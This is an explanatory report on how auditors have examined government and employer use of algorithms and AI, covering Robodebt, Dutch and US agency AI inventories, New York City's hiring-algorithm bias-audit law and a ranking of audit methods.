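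The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which probably also includes people who received a demand but never paid. A class action ended in a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts.

In 2017 the Ombudsman could require officials to produce documents, with penalties for refusing, but the office made only informal requests and trusted officials to answer honestly. It also lacked the power, which Australia's national audit office had used, to search agencies' computer systems directly. The royal commission recommended giving the Ombudsman this power and placing a legal duty on officials to assist investigations. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had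 carried out both recommendations by February 2026.

The royal commission also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that it make the rules behind such decisions available to independent experts. An expert who had Robodebt's averaging rule could have found a false debt just by applying the rule to a hypothetical worker with uneven pay.

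## Audits of how whole governments keep track of their AI

Auditors can examine only a few systems closely. By early 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit was examining three algorithms a year, and at that rate it would need about forty years to cover the AI systems in use across Dutch central government. Another kind of audit covers far more systems without examining the systems themselves. Auditors ask public bodies what AI they use and what checks they have made, then compare the answers and paperwork with the rules.

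In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit published *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, a study based on what 70 central government bodies said about themselves. The bodies reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves about 125 in regular use. For 35% of the systems in use, the bodies did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because they had never set a goal for it. For more than half of their systems, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

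Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. Registration matters less for the roughly two thirds of systems that mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on the public. But even if every registered system came from the remaining third, the register would cover only about one in seven systems in that group.

### What a higher risk class costs

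The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some, sets extra conditions for high-risk systems and has far fewer requirements for the rest. The Dutch bodies put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" class. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, pointed out that the bodies made this assessment themselves and had an incentive to choose the class with the fewest requirements.

A high-risk system needs logs, technical documentation and human oversight, all of which take staff time and give outsiders something to criticise. For example, the extra work might take 400 hours, and an agency that picks too low a class might have a one in twenty chance of being found out and made to do it. Picking the low class would then mean an average of 20 hours of extra work. If the system makes mistakes that the extra work would have prevented, the harm falls mostly on the people it affects, who have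 no say in the classification.

An incentive doesn't prove that anyone has misclassified a system. Irrgang thought that many of the systems carried little risk and were already making government more efficient. But the Court took the labels from the bodies that had chosen them, so its count can't show whether a label is accurate or was chosen for convenience.

Irrgang wanted some form of outside control over higher-risk systems. By March 2026 the Dutch law that would provide it was still a draft, and most of the AI Act's requirements for systems already in government use were more than four years away. The dispute over OXREC, the reoffending tool, shows why it matters who classifies a system, since an agency can argue that its system is not AI at all.

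US federal agencies face a similar choice. Under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, a system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes what follows from each label:

| Label | What the agency must do |
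|---|---|
| High-impact, in regular use | Test the system first, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, build in fail-safes, offer appeals and let users give feedback |
| High-impact, in a limited pilot | The same, but only where practicable |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Review the system, with none of the other steps compulsory |

OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by 3 April 2026. In July the Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact systems, published an updated inventory in which a few of its systems had moved down this table. Its border agency had relabelled an identity-checking tool for travellers as not high-impact, without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation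 since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".

These downgrades may be correct. The department did justify one, for a visa database it described as an advanced search function, and it also moved an airport security tool up to high-impact. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the department gave the least explanation for the decisions that most needed it. Outsiders now have less information for checking the label on the travellers' tool than they had before the downgrade.

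### How auditors check that a list is complete

Federal agencies must keep inventories of their AI and publish them at least once a year where practicable. In December 2023 GAO found that 20 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and that 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some omitted the stage a system had reached. Two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO separately checked the two cybersecurity entries in Homeland Security's inventory and found that one was not AI.

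Homeland Security agreed to correct its AI inventory, but GAO still found gaps in the 2023 version. In February 2026, GAO found that the latest version, published in January, contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. The list had by then grown to more than 200 uses.

But a filled-in field can still be wrong. The January inventory listed an AI translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The department's July update gave the tool's start date as June 2025, so ICE had already been using it for months when the January inventory came out. A check for blank fields would not catch this error, or any system left out of the inventory.

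Auditors need a second list to find systems missing from an inventory. The department's own inspector general had found 66 uses that the department listed in its internal inventory but left off the public one without a formal justification. Auditors could also build a list from records that agencies keep for other reasons. If they found 20 AI systems in payment records and only 12 of them were in the inventory, the inventory would probably cover about 60% of the AI that the agency buys. Its coverage of the free AI that staff use could be higher or lower, so it was useful that Ontario's auditors counted the AI websites that civil servants had visited.

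The public list can leave out many uses of AI even when an agency follows the rules. According to GAO, the IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025. More than half of these (65) were exempt from publication because they were too sensitive or were research and development. GAO also found that the full inventory did not include all the ways the IRS was using AI.

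New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli first audited the city's AI governance in 2023, examining a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. A follow-up in August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory. In City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, a city spokesperson replied that the city's March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This suggests that reporting has improved, that the city uses more AI, or both, but it doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

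### Checks that left no record

An inventory may also say that an agency has tested a system, and auditors can ask to see the test. The inspector general for the US tax service did so for a report published on 28 September 2026. Managers said in interviews that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems and whether it suited the purpose. Of the five cases the inspectors looked at, one had documents describing the testing in detail and four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

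Someone may have tested the data in those four cases, but without a record, a new team cannot repeat the test after the data change, and an auditor cannot judge how thorough it was. Managers acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and said it had already acted on the one about data. It planned to complete impact assessments of the high-impact systems already in use by November 2026, seven months after OMB's general deadline.

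GAO's review of the Pentagon, published on 14 October 2026, relied more on what officials said. It examined "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. The department reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. The uses it examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

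EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that in four of the ten cases, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched the Pentagon's six Responsible AI principles. Engineers normally test a system against its written requirements, so a principle that appears in none of them is easy to overlook. Four respondents said their offices had not identified any operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.

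The three "don't know" answers are probably the most reliable, since officials have little reason to pretend not to know about a system their office is responsible for. The seven "yes" answers are weaker evidence, because IRS managers had also said their checks were in place, but only one case in five had the documents to show it.

GAO warned that the ten cases could not represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, finding the problem in four of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey answers are also fairly old, because GAO collected them between June and August 2025, before the department's January 2026 strategy put much more emphasis on speed. GAO did update its case summaries to March 2026.

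For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO auditors studied 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon and Homeland Security. They read 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They mainly found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms had secured access to data or what testing to require. OMB wanted agencies to share these lessons through a common website, but officials said they were not prepared to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect the lessons.

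An agency can therefore sign a weak contract, and the next agency can make the same mistake. Some companies had offered AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it, which leaves a buyer with little to test the product against. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025. OMB issued its current buying guidance in April 2025, so these contracts cannot be used to judge whether the guidance has helped.

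### Approval without clear rules in Virginia

Unlike most governments in these audits, Virginia has a central office that must approve each use of AI. *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025), by the state legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reports that the state's IT agency had approved over 90 uses by then. At about the same time, JLARC told legislators about gaps in the state's AI registry and agencies' growing frustration with it, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025).

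JLARC followed this with a broader study, published on 13 October 2026. It had been told, among other things, to propose a structure for overseeing AI and to review what other states had done. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that JLARC concluded the IT agency was "falling short", with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk.

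The number of approvals is hard to interpret without such guidance. Two agencies could describe the risks of similar systems very differently, and the IT agency would have no common standard for comparing them. As in Ontario, a product or system could pass an official check without anyone establishing that it was safe. JLARC called for more expertise in state government. Several legislators expect the state to act on AI in its 2027 session (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*).

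### Agreement without the staff to act on it

Audited bodies rarely dispute findings like these. Agreeing to write a policy or complete a list takes little effort, and it is hard to argue that a government should not know what AI it uses. Carrying out the recommendations requires staff, and several of the audits found staff shortages.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to hire more people while the department was restructuring it. The council that was supposed to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of the ten surveyed parts of the department said collaboration could have helped them with difficulties in that period. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

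GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email, and GAO lists both recommendations as open. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that GAO no longer expects the department to act on recommendations just because it agrees with them.

GAO found that staff cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled people to support or develop new AI tools, and that the IRS had no plan for finding more. This may help explain the missing test documents, since a small team under pressure to deliver will probably put running tests ahead of documenting them.

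New York City has been slow to act on audit recommendations it agreed with. More than three years after the 2023 audit, the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. It had not finished the rules for approving tools, the procedures for checking data quality, or the monitoring of accuracy and bias. Risk assessments were still partly voluntary, so an agency could sometimes avoid assessing a doubtful system.

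The city must also create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall has since said there is money for six posts but has announced nothing about the office's work.

### What a complete inventory cannot show

An agency's inventory does not show whether any of its AI systems work, even if the agency lists every system, fills in every field and classifies every risk honestly.

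One example is Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to send facial images, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents to matching systems run by the border agency. Homeland Security lists the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025. ICE states in its entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app. The department answered the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry includes no results from that monitoring and no error rate, so someone the app had wrongly identified could not learn from it whether such mistakes were rare.

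ICE also used a tool called the Hurricane Score from February 2019 until retiring it in 2026. It scored people with open immigration cases from one to five on their risk of absconding, much as OXREC estimates the risk of reoffending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that her "guess" was that the tool had not helped as intended.

Adding a performance field to every inventory would help only if agencies had reliable data to enter. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the IRS's inspector general found the agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable. The Dutch bodies said that 82 of the 141 systems they had abandoned had performed as expected or better, and blamed some of the closures on a lack of capacity for further development. That may well be true, but nobody had written the expectations down, which made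 them easy to meet.

An audit of a single system can find problems that a government-wide count misses. New York City's comptroller, who is separate from the state's, audited MyCity, an online portal for city services that has cost $100 million so far. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found that the portal's AI chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The State Comptroller had asked the technology office responsible for the portal to improve the city's AI governance. That office had still not set up routine monitoring of accuracy, which might have revealed the problem sooner if someone had asked the chatbot questions and checked its answers.

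## An audit of New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City also regulates algorithms that private companies use. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to hire independent auditors to check automated hiring tools for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement.

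### What employers must do

The bill became law in December 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", which range from statistical formulas to modern AI models. Employers use them, for example, to rank CVs or analyse video interviews.

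DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the three main duties of an employer that uses one:

- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of the tool every year
- post a summary of the latest bias audit on its website
- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool will assess

The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day after that. The law sets no pass mark for audits, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that it doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Discrimination law still applies, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

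### The impact ratio

A bias audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool lets through. The main result is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

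Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.73 |

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful difference between groups. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, the ratio for Black applicants is below 0.8, but selecting three more of them would have raised it to 0.8. In small groups, chance alone can easily put a ratio on either side of the line.

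Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the result from Wright and colleagues' smaller, earlier collection, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, at least one will be below 0.8 about 56% of the time. So neither figure shows how many of the tools discriminate.

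### What the ratio leaves out

Many tools give applicants a score rather than a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 65 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the law requires only the first figure.

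Another problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. DCWP does not allow auditors to estimate it, according to JD Supra's *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, $s$ of them selected, and $x$ applicants of unknown race all belong to it, its selection rate is somewhere in the range

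$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

With 50 such applicants in the example above, the Black applicants' impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38, if the other groups' rates stayed the same. If these applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely, 70% of the published ratios they could check might be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

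Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require. If it selected 12 of the 50, the ratio would be between 0.59 and 0.93.

The figures may also have little to do with the employer that publishes them. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that several companies' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical results, probably because the audits used pooled data. If there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which will show almost no difference between groups however biased the real tool is.

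The law also does not require auditors to examine age, disability or pregnancy, and it lets them leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose people at random would get close to a perfect result.

Private auditors also lack audit offices' legal right to see records. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, auditors depend on what the employer or vendor hands over, and they have reported trouble getting the data they wanted. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which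 that auditor failed a tool on anything.

### The review of 32 companies

The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt describe its methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, made test calls to the city's helpline and repeated one of DCWP's checks.

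DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP's reviewers did not use the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

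This is strong evidence that DCWP's check was poor, since both teams reviewed the same companies. It is much weaker evidence of how many employers broke the law, because the 17 violations are only potential ones, nobody has established how many are real, and one company may account for more than one.

The sample also came from lists of published bias audits that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled, so all 32 companies had done at least part of what the law requires. The result does not cover the much larger number of employers that had published no audit.

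### Relying on complaints

DCWP mostly waited for people to complain. It received two complaints about hiring tools in the period the audit covered, according to Hoodline (2026). DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

One reason was that complaints made to 311, the city's helpline, often didn't reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff called 311 to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never got to the agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts the number of test calls at 12, which would mean nine didn't get through to DCWP. With so few calls, the true rate could be anywhere from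 about 43% to 95%, but even 43% would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

The main problem, which even a perfect helpline would not have solved, is that applicants usually find out about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. If the employer illegally gives no notice, applicants have no reason to suspect that software rejected them. Suppose 10,000 people apply to employers that use these tools illegally, 1% of them find out, and one in 20 of those calls the city. That makes five callers, and if three quarters of calls don't reach DCWP, it will hear from about one of them.

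### What DCWP accepted and refused

DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain how to complain, train its staff, track complaints from start to finish and consult the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers, ask for demonstrations of their tools and monitor whether they renew their bias audits each year. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tools.

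But DCWP refused to research why it got so few complaints or to set up ways to find violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might look at some. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond mainly to complaints.

The first argument is weak because, although the audit does not prove that non-compliance is widespread, DCWP turned down the work that could have shown whether it is. The argument about resources is better. Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city administration in office when the bill became law had given it no new resources for the job. Still, following up 17 potential violations at companies DCWP had already reviewed does not seem like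 a huge task.

### Why so few employers publish a bias audit

Researchers noticed the lack of bias audits well before the Comptroller did. For Wright and colleagues' study, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

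An employer that has published no audit may be breaking the law, may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. They stress how much freedom employers have to decide whether the law applies to them.

This freedom comes largely from DCWP's rules, which cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

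- relies on its output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a human judgement or other factors

Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on the CV and 30% on an interview. The law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 33% for the CV and 34% for the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software is the same and most applicants will get the same result. Few recruiters are likely to write such weights down, so even the employer may not know them. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview quoted by NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants, that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covers them.

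They also have reasons to use it, as did the Dutch government bodies that chose their own risk classes. A bias audit costs money, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer. In theory the fines should deter them, since a year of illegal use could cost nearly $550,000 for a single tool. But an employer that expects no inspection can largely ignore the fines.

The other possible explanation is that few employers use tools the law covers. A national survey cited by Workforce Bulletin found that nearly one in four organisations used automation or AI in human resources. At that rate, about 98 of the 391 employers would use some. The 18 published audits would then be enough if the law covered fewer than one in five of those 98, which is plausible under such a narrow definition. But many of the 391 were large employers, which probably use these tools more than average.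 Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applications, though some of that software may only store and sort them.

Some direct evidence suggests that the definition mattered. A specialist interviewed for ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) said several clients had put aside their bias audits after the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition. This is only one person's account, and the clients' decisions may have been legal. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers becoming more cautious about the tools themselves, which would also reduce the number of audits.

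Both explanations are probably partly right, and more searches of company websites won't show which matters more. DCWP could find out by taking a random sample of large employers that have published nothing and asking what software they use and how recruiters treat its output. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas if the employers refuse to answer. The Comptroller's staff looked for uncovered cases in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, but these sources only provide leads and can't be used to estimate a rate.

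Newer state laws leave employers somewhat less room to treat their software as exempt. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will apply even if a tool's output is only a "substantial factor" in the decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law requires notices but no bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in hiring and other covered decisions. Employers in both states still make the first judgement about whether the law covers their software. A city or state could make that judgement easier to check by requiring large employers to declare which hiring tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt.

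### DCWP under a new commissioner

Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. The agency has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial interest in such warnings, but Levine has also said that the city should concentrate on enforcing its existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

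It is unclear how much of this has reached Local Law 144. The AI rule that DCWP proposed in October 2026 is about customer-service chatbots (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law, and the Comptroller's staff described such actions as rare. A City Council bill from 2026 would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. The portal could keep complaints from getting lost at the helpline, but applicants could complain only if they knew that an employer had used a hiring tool on them.

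## What prior approval missed and which audit methods found it

In most of these cases, as with New York City's hiring law, one body checked a system and was satisfied, and someone else later found a fault. The table compares the main cases. Some of the checks in the second column took place after launch, because several audits do not describe any earlier checks.

| System | What approval had checked | What it missed | How long the fault ran | Who found it first | Method |
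|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical note-taking software, Ontario | Vendors' declarations, and notes from two recordings | Errors in all 20 vendors' notes, which barely affected the scores | Since April 2025 | The evaluators during procurement | Comparing notes with recordings |
| Reoffending scores (OXREC), Netherlands | The published formulas, on old Dutch records | Swapped formulas in the software | 2018 to autumn 2025 | Justice inspectorate | Comparing code with formulas |
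| Police crime forecasts, Netherlands | Not reported | Whether past policing skewed the forecasts | About 2015 to at least 2022 | National audit office | Documents and interviews |
| Welfare-fraud model, Rotterdam | Hit rate against a random sample | Higher scores for women and poor speakers of Dutch | 2017 to 2021 at most | City audit office (the risk), journalists (its size) | Documents, then running the model |
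| Benefit-advance model, UK | Some fairness tests, largely inconclusive | Weaker grounds for flagging older claimants | At least April 2024 to March 2025 | The department itself | Its own statistics |
| Unemployment fraud system, Michigan | Not reported | Fraud findings that rested on unanswered questionnaires | October 2013 to autumn 2015 | Claimants | Appeals |
| Income averaging (Robodebt), Australia | A pilot and legal advice | False debts with no basis in law | 2015 to late 2019 | Government lawyers, in 2014 | Legal analysis |
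| Bias audits of hiring tools, New York City | 32 companies' published audits | Most of at least 17 potential violations | July 2023 to June 2025 | State auditors | Repeating the review |

Some of these faults were known early on. Ontario's evaluators, Australian government lawyers and Rotterdam's developers had all put problems on record, but the people in charge did not act on the warnings, so a more thorough test would not have helped much in these cases.

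### Six ways in which approved systems failed

The most common failure was accepting a claim without evidence, as with the Ontario vendors' security declarations and the US tax agency's undocumented data tests. Ontario's identity-checking service is another example. In a directive, the government told ministries to choose AI that can explain its reasoning, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had bought a proprietary product that did not show how it reached its decisions. In each case, the buyer or agency could have asked for proof and did not, though the unsupported claims may still be true.

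Auditors less often find software that differs from the tested model. Besides OXREC, one example is Michigan, where programming mistakes made fraud penalties too low about half the time. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports a milder example at the Dutch probation service. The manuals for the service's three sex-offence lists require a combined score when an officer uses more than one list, but the software doesn't calculate it, so officers may combine the results incorrectly. Auditors found such faults only when they examined software or recalculated cases, which they seldom do, so these faults may be more common than they appear.

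A third failure is using a system on people unlike those in its data. OXREC's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001–2009, but in 2025 Dutch officers were applying them to suspects who had not been convicted. STATIC-99R, one of the sex-offence lists, is based on mostly North American data going back to 1957. In Rotterdam, a model gave young people the highest scores, though its training data included only 52 people under 27. Prior approval can find this problem, as the Dutch validation study did for OXREC, but nobody tested the tool again after the service adopted it.

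Many bodies also stopped checking after launch. The Algemene Rekenkamer audited nine algorithms and found that organisations processing large numbers of cases often relied on error messages, and took the absence of messages as proof that the algorithm worked. Error messages would not have revealed the fault in OXREC, because a swapped formula still produces an ordinary-looking percentage. Ontario's government planned to track AI projects after its steering committee had endorsed them, but the ministry had not decided who would do this, how or when. The main exception is the British benefits department, which discovered the problem with older claimants through its own tests.

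Auditors often found that nobody was clearly responsible. At the Dutch probation service, no single person or committee was in charge of the risk tools, and knowledge about them was scattered across three organisations. In Rotterdam, nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms. The evidence that this caused the other failures is weak, because auditors look for unclear responsibilities in almost every audit and often find them, including in places where nothing else has gone wrong. Clear responsibility also isn't enough to prevent failures. Robodebt had identifiable senior officials in charge, and some of them misled the people checking it.

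Many bodies assumed that a person would catch mistakes but did little to make sure of it. Ontario did not require the software to ask doctors to confirm that they had read their notes. The probation service required officers to reach their own conclusion, but showed them the score just before they did.

Robodebt's central fault doesn't fit any of these six. The software applied its rule correctly, to the right people, and the rule was unlawful.

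### Whether human review catches errors

Human review matters more than the other safeguards because so many audited bodies relied on it to answer criticism. It works only if the reviewer looks at the output, can recognise an error, and is willing to overrule the system.

In actual use by the probation service, officers' conclusions matched OXREC's risk band in 78% of cases and matched the sex-offence lists in 82%. Officers can see how many points each answer adds on the sex-offence lists, but cannot see OXREC's weights. If seeing the workings made officers more critical, they should have agreed with the lists less often than with OXREC. This comparison is only suggestive, because the lists cover different offenders and may be right more often. The inspectors also cite a university study which found that OXREC was the strongest influence on officers' judgements about violent reoffending.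 Officers told the inspectors that the tool meant they had to think less and give fewer reasons of their own.

Experiments can show whether AI advice changes people's decisions or only matches what they would have decided anyway, because researchers control what advice people see. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people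 had to make a decision, which is what most of the audited systems are for.

The usual explanation is automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer too readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) tested this with three experiments in the Netherlands, the last on 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. So the problem may be that people defer to advice in general, in which case warning officials about computers won't help much.

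Even a reasonable reviewer can leave the total number of errors almost unchanged. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the 900 correct results. That removes 50 errors and adds 45, so 95 remain.

Hiding the score from reviewers, as the British department does, is a better safeguard than the sign-off button that auditors recommended in Ontario, because a doctor could click the button without reading the note. An agency could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them known errors, in an exercise that doesn't affect real people, and counting how many they find. None of the audited bodies appears to have done this.

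### Ranking the methods

For finding wrong outputs, the methods in these cases rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Running the model or recalculating its results.** Journalists did this in Rotterdam, and the Dutch inspectors did it for every possible combination of OXREC's inputs. Michigan's auditors did it by hand for 25 penalties.
2. **Reading the code against the specification.** This told the inspectors exactly what was wrong with OXREC.
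3. **Redoing somebody else's review.** New York's auditors did this with published bias audits, and Michigan's agency with its own fraud findings.
4. **Analysing statistics on results.** The British fairness figures and Michigan's lost appeals pointed to a problem, but each depended on which cases the agency had counted.
5. **Reading documents.** This is how auditors found most of the missing tests, contracts and assessments. It reveals a wrong output only if somebody else has already recorded one, as in Ontario.
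6. **Interviews and surveys.** These show only what officials believe.

The order of the top two depends on how common the fault is. If it affects a share $q$ of cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ cases contains none of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Auditors who check 25 cases have about a 7% chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of cases, and a 78% chance of missing one that affects 1%. A careful reader of the code can find either fault, because the faulty line is visible however rarely the software uses it.

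The ranking of audit methods changes for other kinds of fault. Recalculating a Robodebt debt with the department's own rule would have given the same wrong answer. It took payslips to find the error and legal advice to show that it was unlawful. Reading the code could not show whether the Dutch police's crime forecasts were biased, because the possible bias was in the crime records.

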